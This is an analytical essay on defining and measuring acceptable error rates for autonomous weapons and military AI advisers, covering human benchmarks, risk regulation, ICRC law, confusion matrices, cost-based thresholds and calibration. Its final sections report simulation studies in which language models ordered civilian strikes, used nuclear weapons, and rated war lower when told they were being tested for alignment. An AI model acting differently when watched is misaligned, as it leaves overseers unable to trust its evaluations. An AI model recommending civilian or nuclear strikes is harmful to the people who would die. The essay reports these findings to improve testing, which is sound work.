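Another benchmark is how well soldiers do the same job. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than they do, refusing to use it will lead to avoidable deaths. Schmitt and Thurnher make this argument against a ban on autonomous weapons, which would stop a commander from using a more discriminating machine but still allow a less discriminating weapon with a human operator. They add that the law may not demand more of an autonomous system than of one that people control.

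Military personnel make such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they thought it was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq to identify them by sight, but still mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

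Good information doesn't always prevent such errors. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were hurt, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

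These cases show that capable people make mistakes, but they don't show how often. Friendly-fire statistics don't either. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle in the 1991 Gulf War, or about 24 percent. The share was high partly because Iraqi forces killed few Americans, and it doesn't account for the times a gunner saw a friendly vehicle and correctly held fire.

The evidence on civilians has the same gap. Lewis and Ilachinski's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a report for the US research organisation CNA, combined earlier CNA studies of several thousand real incidents over about fifteen years in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The researchers looked for the mechanism behind each incident and sorted the mechanisms into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification (CNA, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate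 Civilian Harm*, 2021). Collateral damage occurs when the force attacks a valid target and harms civilians nearby, while misidentification occurs when it mistakes civilians for the target. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* puts the number of incidents at over 2,000 and traces every one to at least one of 12 pathways.

This work helps explain why civilians die. For example, Lewis and Ilachinski point out that a precision-guided bomb does not protect civilians whom the crew has mistaken for fighters. But the researchers started with incidents in which civilians were harmed, so they had no count of the occasions on which soldiers identified people correctly. To calculate a human false-alarm rate, someone would have to find the denominator, as with the F-16 crashes.

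A benchmark based on current human performance would also treat existing faults as acceptable. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis disputes the claim that civilian casualties have no systemic causes and says that the same patterns recur "again and again". If better procedures could fix some of those faults, matching today's soldiers would be a low standard for a machine.

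### The 2024 comparison between soldiers and Maven

In 2024, *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* in the Kyiv Independent relayed Bloomberg's direct comparison of people and software, in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling to 30 percent in snow. Recognition software has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are not evidence about the Maven that US forces use today, but they do illustrate how hard it is to make a fair comparison.

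The percentages seem to be the share of tanks that each side recognised, so the miss rate would be the remainder. They don't measure false alarms, so useless software that labelled every vehicle a tank would score 100 percent. The figures, as relayed, also don't include a score for soldiers looking for tanks in snow, so it isn't clear how much of Maven's drop was due to the software and how much to tanks being harder to see in those conditions.

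The tasks differ too. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers in a command post confirmed the choice, and the system then messaged a rocket launcher. The soldiers were checking a suggestion in safety, a very different job from Ramos's on the ridgeline. The software was also searching more imagery than people could easily get through. If an analyst recognises 84 percent of the tanks in the images he opens, that figure leaves out any tanks in the rest.

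A fair test would therefore give trained crews and the software the same footage and time, and record both kinds of error for each. Suppose crews in such a test mislabelled 4 percent of civilian vehicles in the desert and missed 10 percent of military ones. The drone software, with error rates of 2 percent and 10 percent, would meet the human benchmark there, even in autonomous mode. It wouldn't meet the benchmark in a town, where nobody has tested either the crews or the software.

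Even if drones and human gunners have the same average error rate, the drones are more likely to make the same mistake all at once. A tired gunner's mistake is usually limited to that gunner, but every drone in a fleet runs the same software. If a bus company adopts a paint scheme that the software mistakes for camouflage, all the drones may misidentify its buses on the same morning. An authority could allow for this by setting the machine's error limit well below the human rate, say at half. Any such margin would be partly arbitrary, but others could see it and argue about it.

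The human benchmark also leaves out the possibility that people and software do best together. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest software that warns a crew when civilians enter the target area, or when it has started tracking a different vehicle. Better information might have helped in Kabul in August 2021, when a US drone strike killed civilians by mistake. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the Air Force's inspector general partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video. He also cites an argument that the legal duty of constant care for civilians includes trying to use new technology such as AI. If crews using the drone software mislabelled only 1 percent of civilian vehicles, 1 percent would be the rate to beat, and the software on its own would fail.

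### Reliability for a particular task and crew

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Nathan Wood argues that a system's reliability depends on who uses it and for what task. He thinks the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using traditional ones, rather than between a machine's score and a person's.

His example is a rifle whose only fault is that it sometimes jams. It may jam more often in a tropical forest than in a temperate one, and most often in a sandy desert, so no single figure describes how often it jams. Results also depend on the user. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech and keeps it out of the delicate parts will probably get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory.

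Wood also discusses missiles that home in on radar transmitters, as the Harpy drone does. If a unit fires such a missile near civilian transmitters and it hits one, Wood would say the missile behaved predictably and its users were negligent. On this view, a weapon that makes dangerous mistakes in one setting can be acceptable in another, as long as its users know the difference between the two settings.

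This makes it easy to excuse a bad weapon, because a manufacturer could blame almost any wrongful strike on the crew. But if testers use Wood's own measure and count the mistakes that ordinary crews make with the weapon, a design that is easy to misuse will score badly, whoever is to blame. There are also far too many combinations of crew, task and setting to test them all, but a force can test a few typical ones and forbid the others until it has tested them.

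The invented drone's 2 percent figure would apply only to the people who ran the desert trials, who were probably specialists. A unit with two days' training might choose worse altitudes or let dust build up on the lens. An error limit should therefore specify the users along with the system, task and setting. Wood thinks an autonomous weapon might be permissible for clearing an enemy trench system without an operator approving each attack, if its users restricted it to that place and a short time. He reasons that artillery could shell the same trenches without anyone making further judgments between rounds. His argument improves how a force measures error, but he doesn't give an acceptable error rate.

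### Risk thresholds set by regulation

In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose that an international forum decide how much risk is tolerable. They borrow the UN climate science panel's method of combining four factors: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. For a weapon, the hazard might be poor target recognition or a large warhead. Exposure covers the people and things within reach, and vulnerability is how badly they could be harmed. The response is whatever reduces the danger, such as remote deactivation or software that keeps the weapon inside a set area.

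This method has the advantage of including the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. The drone with a 2 percent false-alarm rate would pose less risk with a small warhead and a working off switch than with cluster munitions and no way to recall it.

The next step is a matrix with five levels of severity, from minimal to major, and five bands of likelihood, each 20 percentage points wide. Each combination is rated negligible, low, high or extreme. The matrix is meant only as a starting point, and the drone example shows why it needs more work. If "likelihood" means the chance that the software mislabels one civilian vehicle, 2 percent falls in the lowest band, where even major harm rates as a low risk. But if it means the chance of at least one such mistake while the drone passes 100 civilian vehicles, and the mistakes are independent, the likelihood is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>,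 or about 87 percent. This falls in the highest band, where major harm rates as extreme. A regulator could therefore approve or ban the same weapon depending on whether it measured likelihood per vehicle or per 100 vehicles.

The lowest band is also too wide for weapons, because it would treat a 19 percent chance of hitting a bus the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance. Blanchard and colleagues mention continuous scales as a possible improvement, and a regulator would almost certainly need them.

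A better feature of the proposal is that it would adjust the likelihood assigned to a risk according to how much is known. A risk in the lowest band with weak evidence could then count the same as one in the next band with strong evidence. This would give developers a reason to test more, since a good result from only a few trials would do little to lower the rating.

Finally, the forum would weigh the risk against the benefits, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

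W = (I × A) / (C × B)

Here, I is how seriously the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and A is the general weight the community gives that principle. C is the importance of the competing interest, such as national security, in the case at hand, and B is that interest's general weight. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours allowing the weapon. The paper assigns no numbers because there is no consensus on them and any choice could look arbitrary.

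That leaves the hard part to the forum, and it isn't clear who should sit on it. The paper lists military bodies, civilian populations and humanitarian organisations as relevant parties, but describes defining a global community for this purpose as difficult. The people most likely to die from a false alarm live where wars are fought, and many of them have no government able to speak for them. The states that build the weapons hold most of the test data and can block agreement in the UN talks.

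A single defence ministry could start on a smaller scale by publishing its own thresholds and reasons. Civilian safety regulators already make such trade-offs, for instance under the British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. But they answer to a public that includes the people at risk, while a defence ministry would mostly be setting thresholds for risks to foreigners. For the drone, the most likely result is permission to operate in empty desert, with a fixed boundary and an off switch, but not in the town. However, the method could support almost any answer until someone chooses the weights.

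### The legal case that no rate is enough

The ICRC agrees that a weapon's reliability and accuracy are critical, but argues that they alone can't make an attack lawful. The law's duties fall on people, who must judge each attack in its context and answer for the result. Since the person who switches on an autonomous weapon can't know exactly what will trigger it, they must assess in advance every strike it might make, over the whole area and for as long as it is active.

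This is feasible only if the possibilities are few. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and require supervision by someone able to intervene.

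Whether a vehicle is a lawful target often depends on how people are using it, as it did with the school building in Minab, so better recognition wouldn't solve the problem. A civilian lorry that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that searches for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers and detects similar trucks carrying fleeing families.

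The ICRC comes close to a rule for the hypothetical drone. It considers activating a weapon against troop carriers an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. This would rule out using the drone in the town, because 20 false alarms could be expected among 1,000 vehicles, and cutting the rate to 0.2 percent would still leave two. The drone could attack tanks on its own in an empty desert, under supervision, but it could not search for converted pickup trucks even there.

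Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people still make the necessary judgments, but earlier, when they program the weapon and when they launch it. The ICRC partly agrees, since it also places the legal assessment at the moment of activation. They disagree about how far ahead a commander can foresee what the weapon will encounter. The American requirement of appropriate human judgment doesn't settle this question.

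Some experts at the SIPRI workshop thought the present limits were technical rather than legal. Some governments and experts also accept that machines may one day recognise targets as well as people do. They could well be right about tanks, and a low enough error rate might then be sufficient. The ICRC's argument is much stronger for lorries and pickups, because the software would also have to determine who is using the vehicle and why.

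### The dignity objection

The moral argument about dignity is separate, and the ICRC's legal paper leaves ethics out. The argument is that nobody should be killed unless another person has decided that they should be. A soldier can recognise a target as a human being and choose not to fire, whereas software can only compare sensor readings with a profile, so it treats its victim as an object to sort. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised this concern in 2013. Ramos makes a related point from experience when he writes that computers "do not see a child, a rifle, or a broom". He would let AI inform decisions in close combat but not make them, even though his own judgment failed him in Afghanistan.

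Setting an error rate can't resolve this objection, which applies even when the software is right and the target is lawful. Some governments, and the ICRC in other work, also see a legal basis for it in the Martens Clause, a treaty provision that refers to "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". Bruun and colleagues report that others don't accept that reading.

Critics reply that war is already impersonal. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and pilots fire at aircraft beyond visual range. Human feeling doesn't reliably protect anyone either, and Schmitt and Thurnher cite Rwanda and the Balkans as places where emotion led to atrocities. A civilian in the desert might prefer a machine that is wrong 2 percent of the time to a soldier who is wrong 4 percent.

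This last reply is the strongest, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A defendant might reasonably refuse to let a formula convict him even if it made fewer mistakes than juries, because he thinks he is owed a hearing by people. An artillery officer has at least decided to attack a particular place at a particular time. Whether that is enough to respect the people who die there is a moral question that testing the software could not settle.

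If the objection is sound, it rules out more than the ICRC's legal proposals do. It would bar the drone from autonomously attacking a crewed tank, even in an empty desert, but not an uncrewed vehicle. It would allow operator-approved strikes only if the operator had really considered the target. After press reports about Israel's Lavender targeting system, critics doubted that its operators did this. People who accept the objection still need an error limit, because a drone allowed to attack only uncrewed vehicles will sometimes mistake a crewed vehicle for an uncrewed one.

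## Defining the error and setting the decision threshold

Before an authority can set a limit on the error rate, it has to define what counts as a mistake, how serious each kind of mistake is, and what total to divide the mistakes by. Two testers who define these differently can watch the same drone over the same town and report error rates that differ by more than a factor of ten.

### Which errors count

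In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that could supposedly tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that during the demonstration the software marked a person walking in a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. A tester who scored only vehicles would have missed this error. A list of possible errors should therefore start from everything that will be in the sensor's view during use, including people, trees and wrecks.

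Some false alarms are also much worse than others. Suppose 10 of the 950 civilian vehicles in a town are ambulances, and the hypothetical drone wrongly nominates half of the ambulances and 1 percent of the other vehicles. That makes about 14 false alarms, or 1.5 percent of civilian vehicles, which would meet an error limit of 2 percent. Averaging the separate rates for ambulances and other vehicles instead gives 25.5 percent. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes both ways of averaging. An authority that cares about ambulances would do better to give them their own limit, since either average can hide a high error rate for a rare group.

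### A thousand vehicles

Suppose that the supplier has retrained the drone's software since the desert trials. It now detects 95 percent of military vehicles, up from 90 percent, and still labels 2 percent of civilian ones as military. The drone examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are military. On average, the results look like this:

| | Nominated | Not nominated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
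| Civilian | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 66.5 | 933.5 | 1,000 |

Engineers call this a confusion matrix. The software labels 978.5 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, an overall accuracy of about 98 percent. But only 47.5 of its 66.5 nominations are correct, a precision of 71 percent. If an operator attacked every vehicle the software nominated, more than a quarter of the vehicles attacked would be civilian.

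Accuracy looks good here mainly because most vehicles are civilian and easy to rule out as targets. Software that never nominated a target would be 95 percent accurate. The Department of Defense guidebook gives a more extreme example, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack. It would be right 99.99999 percent of the time but useless, because it would never warn of an attack.

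If half of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the same software makes 475 correct nominations and 10 wrong ones, so its precision rises to 98 percent. Its accuracy falls slightly, to 96.5 percent, even though each nomination is far more likely to be correct. If only 5 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, it makes 4.75 correct nominations and 19.9 wrong ones, and its precision is 19 percent.

The general formula is

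precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

where d is the share of military vehicles detected, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate, meaning the share of all the vehicles that are military. Because of b, a precision measured in one place doesn't carry over to another. A test range may well have a much higher base rate than a real town, since testers need enough military vehicles to measure the miss rate. A supplier who reports 98 percent precision from such a range could be telling the truth about software that will be wrong in more than a quarter of its nominations in the town.

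A successful campaign can also lower the base rate. If the army destroys 25 of the 50 military vehicles, the drone will find about 24 of the remaining 25 on its next pass and still raise 19 false alarms, so its precision will drop from 71 to 56 percent. A commander can raise the base rate by sending the drone only where most vehicles are military, which is a large part of why limits on area and duration help.

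These figures assume that the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same from place to place, which is optimistic. Even if they do, reaching 95 percent precision when 50 of 1,000 vehicles are military would require cutting false alarms from 19 to 2.5, a false-alarm rate of about 0.26 percent.

### Errors per vehicle, per nomination or per hour

The 19 false alarms are 2 percent of the civilian vehicles and 29 percent of the nominations. If the drone took ten hours to examine the 1,000 vehicles, they are also 19 per mission and 1.9 per hour. Each figure is correct, and each is useful to someone:

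- The rate per civilian vehicle is the best one for comparing two versions of the software, because it doesn't depend on how many military vehicles are present.
- The rate per nomination tells an operator how much to trust the next one.
- The rate per engagement counts only nominations that led to an attack, so it depends on how many mistakes the operator catches as well as on the software.
- The rate per mission tells a commander, and the people below, how many mistakes to expect.
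- The rate per hour suits equipment that runs continuously, such as a missile-warning sensor that has no obvious list of objects to count.

The error rate per vehicle is the easiest to make look better than it is. If the software scores each frame of video separately, a tester could count one parked bus as 300 correct results. Including sheds and cows among the "objects examined" would also lower the rate without making drivers any safer.

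Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes target selection as a process in which a force narrows a pool of candidates in stages, using operational, legal and other criteria. The denominator of an error rate therefore depends on the stage at which counting starts. If planners have already excluded the roads that buses use, the software will encounter fewer buses, and the force will make fewer mistakes per mission with the same software. A limit should state both the unit and the stage, or a programme will be able to pick whichever combination makes its error rate look best.

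### Moving the threshold

Suppose that engineers try a lower and a higher decision threshold on the same 1,000 vehicles, 50 of them military:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct nominations | False alarms | Missed targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 8% | 49.5 | 76 | 0.5 | 39% |
| Original | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 19 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.2% | 40 | 1.9 | 10 | 95% |

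Raising the threshold from the original setting avoids 17 false alarms but makes the drone miss 7.5 more military vehicles. Testers often plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Changing the threshold selects a different point on the same curve. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better curve, which takes better software or a better camera.

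A common shortcut is to choose the threshold or model with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate into a single figure and treats them as equally important. The Department of Defense points out that in most real missions, decision-makers would prefer one of two models with the same F1 score over the other. It wants testers to check that the measures used to train and assess a model match what matters to the people who will use it in combat, and warns that the wrong measure can be worse than none.

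### The cost rule

Anyone who picks a threshold is deciding how many missed targets are worth one wrongful attack. They can make that decision openly and calculate the threshold from it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle of choosing the label with the lowest expected cost.

Let the harm of missing a real target be 1 and the harm of a wrongful attack be k. Let p be the probability that the vehicle in view is a real target.

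- If the drone attacks, there is a probability of 1 − p that the attack is wrongful, so the expected harm is k × (1 − p).
- If it holds fire, there is a probability of p that it has missed a target, so the expected harm is p.

Attacking does less expected harm when k × (1 − p) is smaller than p, so the rule is to attack only if p is greater than k/(k + 1).

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the drone should attack whenever the vehicle is more likely than not to be a target. If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 19/20, or 95 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 percent. The threshold approaches 100 percent as k rises but never reaches it, so any finite k allows some wrongful attacks.

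The rule applies to each vehicle, not to the batch average. A batch of nominations with 95 percent precision may include some vehicles that are almost certainly military and others that are only slightly more likely to be military than not. With k at 19, the drone should leave the doubtful ones alone, even though the batch average looks good enough.

With k at 19 and the original threshold, a drone that attacked everything it nominated in the whole batch would do 361 units of harm through wrongful attacks (19 × 19) and 2.5 through missed targets, or 363.5 in total. This is about seven times the harm of never attacking, which would miss all 50 targets and do 50 units of harm. At the original threshold, the drone is worth using on its own only if a wrongful attack is less than 2.5 times as bad as a missed target, and few people would accept that if the attack hit a busload of civilians. At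 the higher threshold the total harm is 46.1, only slightly less than that of never attacking.

If half of the vehicles are military, the original threshold results in 215 units of harm, compared with 500 for never attacking. The drone is then clearly worth using, even though the software and the value of k are unchanged.

### An incoming missile and a parked lorry

For a ship under attack, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. A missed missile can kill much of the crew, while a false alarm might waste an interceptor on a bird or a piece of debris. If missing the missile is 50 times as bad as wasting the interceptor, k is 1/50 and the threshold is about 2 percent, so the ship should shoot at anything with a higher chance than that of being a missile. For a lorry in a town, with k at 19, the threshold is 95 percent.

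The low threshold is safe only if false alarms are harmless. The crew of the Vincennes were also defending a ship, but the object they shot down was an airliner. Where airliners fly, k is far above 1/50 for any object that might be one, though it could stay low for a small object flying fast just above the water. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each case can have its own threshold when costs differ between cases. The easiest environments are those with no civilians to hit. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives undersea warfare as an example where a force could probably use an autonomous weapon lawfully in limited situations.

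The rule compares attacking now with missing the target altogether, but the drone may be able to wait. If it can circle over a parked lorry and look again with almost no downside, holding fire does much less harm than losing the target would, so k is higher and the threshold should be too.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule requires the probability that a vehicle is a target, but the software produces only a score. The score can be used as that probability if it is calibrated, meaning that 95 percent of vehicles that score 0.95 are military, and likewise for every other score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) includes a proof that if a decision-maker has only a calibrated score, the best strategy is to treat it as the true probability.

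Software can distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, it could give every military vehicle a score of 0.6 and every civilian vehicle a lower one. Every vehicle scored 0.6 would be military, so the correct score would be 1, but with a threshold of 95 percent the software would never attack any of them.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 40 to 49 percent, it rained 8 times out of 15, or 53 percent, so their forecasts were slightly too low. Nobody can check the calibration of a single forecast or a single score. Checking it requires many vehicles with similar scores, and a small test will have few of them near the top of the scale.

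Many machine-learning methods produce overconfident scores unless their developers take steps to prevent it. If only 80 percent of the vehicles that score 0.95 are military, a commander who has chosen k = 19 is behaving as if k were at most 4 for those vehicles. Engineers can often correct the overconfidence after training by scoring vehicles that the software hasn't seen before, recording how often each score was right, and fitting a curve that converts the old scores into better ones. But Silva Filho and colleagues show that Platt scaling, a popular S-shaped curve, can fit underconfident scores well but may make overconfident ones worse. It also distorts scores that were already calibrated.

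Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose the drone's scores are perfectly calibrated on a range where half of the vehicles are military. A score of 0.95 there means odds of 19 to 1 that the vehicle is military. In the town, where 50 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the odds before looking at the vehicle are 1 to 19 instead of even. The same score therefore means odds 19 times lower, or 1 to 1, so a vehicle that scores 0.95 has a 50 percent chance of being civilian. Without recalibration, a vehicle in the town would need a score of about 0.997 to have a 95 percent chance of being military.

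Engineers can make this correction without retraining the software, as long as they know the new base rate and the vehicles look much the same in both places. In a war, neither is certain. The enemy may hide its vehicles or paint them to look civilian, and adjusting for the base rate won't fix that. Scores can also be calibrated on average but wrong for a particular type of vehicle, such as white minibuses, so testers should check each main type separately.

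The force shouldn't let a supplier quote a confidence score as if it were the probability of being right. It should ask where the supplier calibrated the score, on what mix of vehicles, and how many of those vehicles had scores near the threshold.

### Objections to weighing lives

Some people reject the rule because it weighs lives against military gains. If a wrongful attack is 19 times as bad as a missed target, then missing 20 targets would be worse than killing a family in a car. Many people think a family has a right not to be attacked, regardless of what the attacker gains. The dignity objection to autonomous weapons has a similar basis.

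The usual reply is that every threshold implies a value of k, even if no one has written it down. Solving the rule for k gives k = t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold as a true probability. A force that attacks at 90 percent certainty is acting as if a wrongful attack were 9 times as bad as a missed target. Refusing to name k doesn't avoid the trade-off, and it makes it harder for others to see when k is too low. Both errors can also kill people, because a launcher that the drone misses may fire on soldiers or another town.

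Any threshold can be described as a trade-off, but it doesn't follow that it has to be chosen as one. A criminal court demands proof beyond reasonable doubt without working out how many guilty people it would acquit to avoid convicting one innocent person. Similarly, an authority could set a minimum certainty for attacks near civilians and refuse to lower it, however valuable the target. The authority could still use the cost rule to set thresholds above that minimum and to see what trade-off the minimum implies.

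In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) object to treating the required certainty as a single threshold, because they think it does not reflect how forces select targets in practice. But the cost rule's threshold changes with k, so it can allow more doubt about a tank that is firing on troops than about one that is parked. Setting k is harder, because it has to reflect everything that a careful commander would weigh, and a commander might not be able to put all of that into a number.

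Someone still has to choose k, and the supplier is a poor choice but may end up doing it by accident. If engineers build the relative cost of errors into the software's training, officers will not see the value of k. Elkan recommends training the software on the data as they are, then applying the costs to its estimated probabilities. That would allow an official to set k and an inspector to check it. Senior officials could reasonably set a minimum k for each kind of target and setting, which commanders could raise but not lower. The people most at risk would still have no say, which is a good reason for governments to publish the minimum values.

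If people can't agree on a value for k, a range can be enough. At the original threshold, the drone does more harm than good in the town for any k above 2.5, so someone who thinks k should be 10 and someone who thinks it should be 1,000 can both conclude that the drone should not attack there on its own.

### Advice that has no right answer

The drone's errors are easy to recognise because a tester who parks a lorry on a range knows that it is a lorry. But armed forces also use language models to summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. If a model recommends blockading a port, experts may disagree about whether that was wise, even years later. The cost rule is little help here because it requires the probability that something is true, and there is no agreed fact to which a probability could be assigned.

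One option is to count unacceptable responses instead of incorrect ones. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines accuracy as the probability that a system gives an acceptable response to an input from a stated range. It distinguishes accuracy from variability, which is how much the response changes when the same input is repeated exactly, and from stability, which is how much the response changes when the input changes slightly. Testers can measure variability and stability without knowing the best response, but to measure accuracy they must first specify which responses are unacceptable.

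In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) drew the line at strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. In each simulated air conflict, one model played all six fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing three actions per nation each turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, all now old. Llama 3.1 ordered at least one civilian strike in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth.

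The choice of unit matters as much here as it does for the drone. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, or about 1.4 percent of its 252 actions (six nations taking three actions each per turn for 14 turns). A supplier could cite the 1.4 percent figure and a critic the two-thirds figure for the same behaviour.

Drinkall also measured severity by giving each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city, and averaging over the strikes a model chose. The average is useful for comparing models, but adding ten bridge strikes to a plan would lower it while increasing total casualties. A limit on severity should therefore apply to the total or to the worst strike, which Drinkall also measures.

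Most legal problems are less obvious than bombing a hospital. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Three military-law experts turned legal principles into checklists, for example to compare the expected military advantage with the likely civilian harm. The paper reports how often each model's recommendation complied when it had an opportunity to break a legal constraint. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31 percent of the time. Compressing the Llama model to make it run faster cut its compliance to 7.5 percent, so a force that compresses a model to fit on a vehicle needs to measure its error rate again.

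Refusals should be counted separately. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and, in the rest, complied in 88.5 percent of the opportunities. DeepSeek-V3.2 complied less often, at 82.2 percent, but refused 4.4 percent of the scenarios. If a refusal counts as a failure to help, and the scenarios have similar numbers of constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro gave acceptable help about 72 percent of the time and DeepSeek about 79 percent, which reverses their order. Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on the use, since it is probably harmless in a planning exercise but could be serious if staff have come to depend on the model.

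The three language models that applied the checklists in this study were also among the nine under test, which weakens the scoring. Majority voting limits the effect if a model scores its own answers leniently, but independent human scorers would be more convincing for a real approval decision.

### Counting inconsistency

A model that recommends restraint on one run and a nuclear threat on the next must be wrong at least once, even if nobody can say which answer is right. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes an early attempt to measure such inconsistency in free-text answers by scoring differences in meaning rather than wording. All five models tested were inconsistent well beyond what rephrasing would explain.

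The largest recent experiment uses multiple-choice questions, which make agreement easier to count. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models 9,514 questions about nuclear policy five times each, shuffling the options every time. The options in escalation questions ranged from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Models gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43 percent of these questions, ranging from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24 percent of the escalation questions, the same model chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

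Such figures depend on the number of runs. If a model gives one of two answers 90 percent of the time, two runs will agree 82 percent of the time, but all five of five runs will agree only 59 percent of the time. A limit on inconsistency therefore has to be set for a specific number of runs. It should also give more weight to large differences than to small ones, because switching between two kinds of conventional response is less alarming than switching to a nuclear threat. Jensen and colleagues do this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

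Alpha can mislead for much the same reason that accuracy does. DeepSeek's five runs agreed on practically every question about whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, yet their alpha was about zero. Almost every answer was the same, so chance alone would have produced nearly perfect agreement. It is safer to report the raw share of agreement as well.

A consistent model can also give bad advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. A force would need separate limits on how often a model gives unacceptable advice and how much its advice varies.

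### How wording and deadlines change the answer

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, but an error rate measured without deadlines would have been a poor guide to how this model behaved with them.

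The games also show why testers must decide whether to count choices or outcomes. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, but 14 percent of its games ended in one. In those games, it had already chosen an extreme step when the simulation, which sometimes replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents, escalated to all-out war. Counting only choices would give a rate of zero and miss that GPT-5.2 had escalated far enough for one accident to cause all-out war.

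Some failures appear only across many answers. None of the three models ever chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing. Refusing to concede may be sensible in any one turn, so a tester who scored each recommendation separately would not notice the pattern. But a leader whose adviser never suggests conceding, in more than 300 turns, is missing a whole class of options.

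Small changes to a prompt, such as its language, can affect a model's advice as much as a deadline can. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In a scenario where the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in most runs in every language. The prompt presented the decision as a game, told the model to win and made launching the surest way to win, so these rates are weak evidence of how models would behave in real crises. They still show that a force can't assume an error rate measured in English will hold for an ally who works in another language.

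Models may behave better because they are being tested, which makes their test results harder to trust. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score fell. Without the sentence, the chance of winning had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 of them, mainly because the models gave less weight to the chance of winning.

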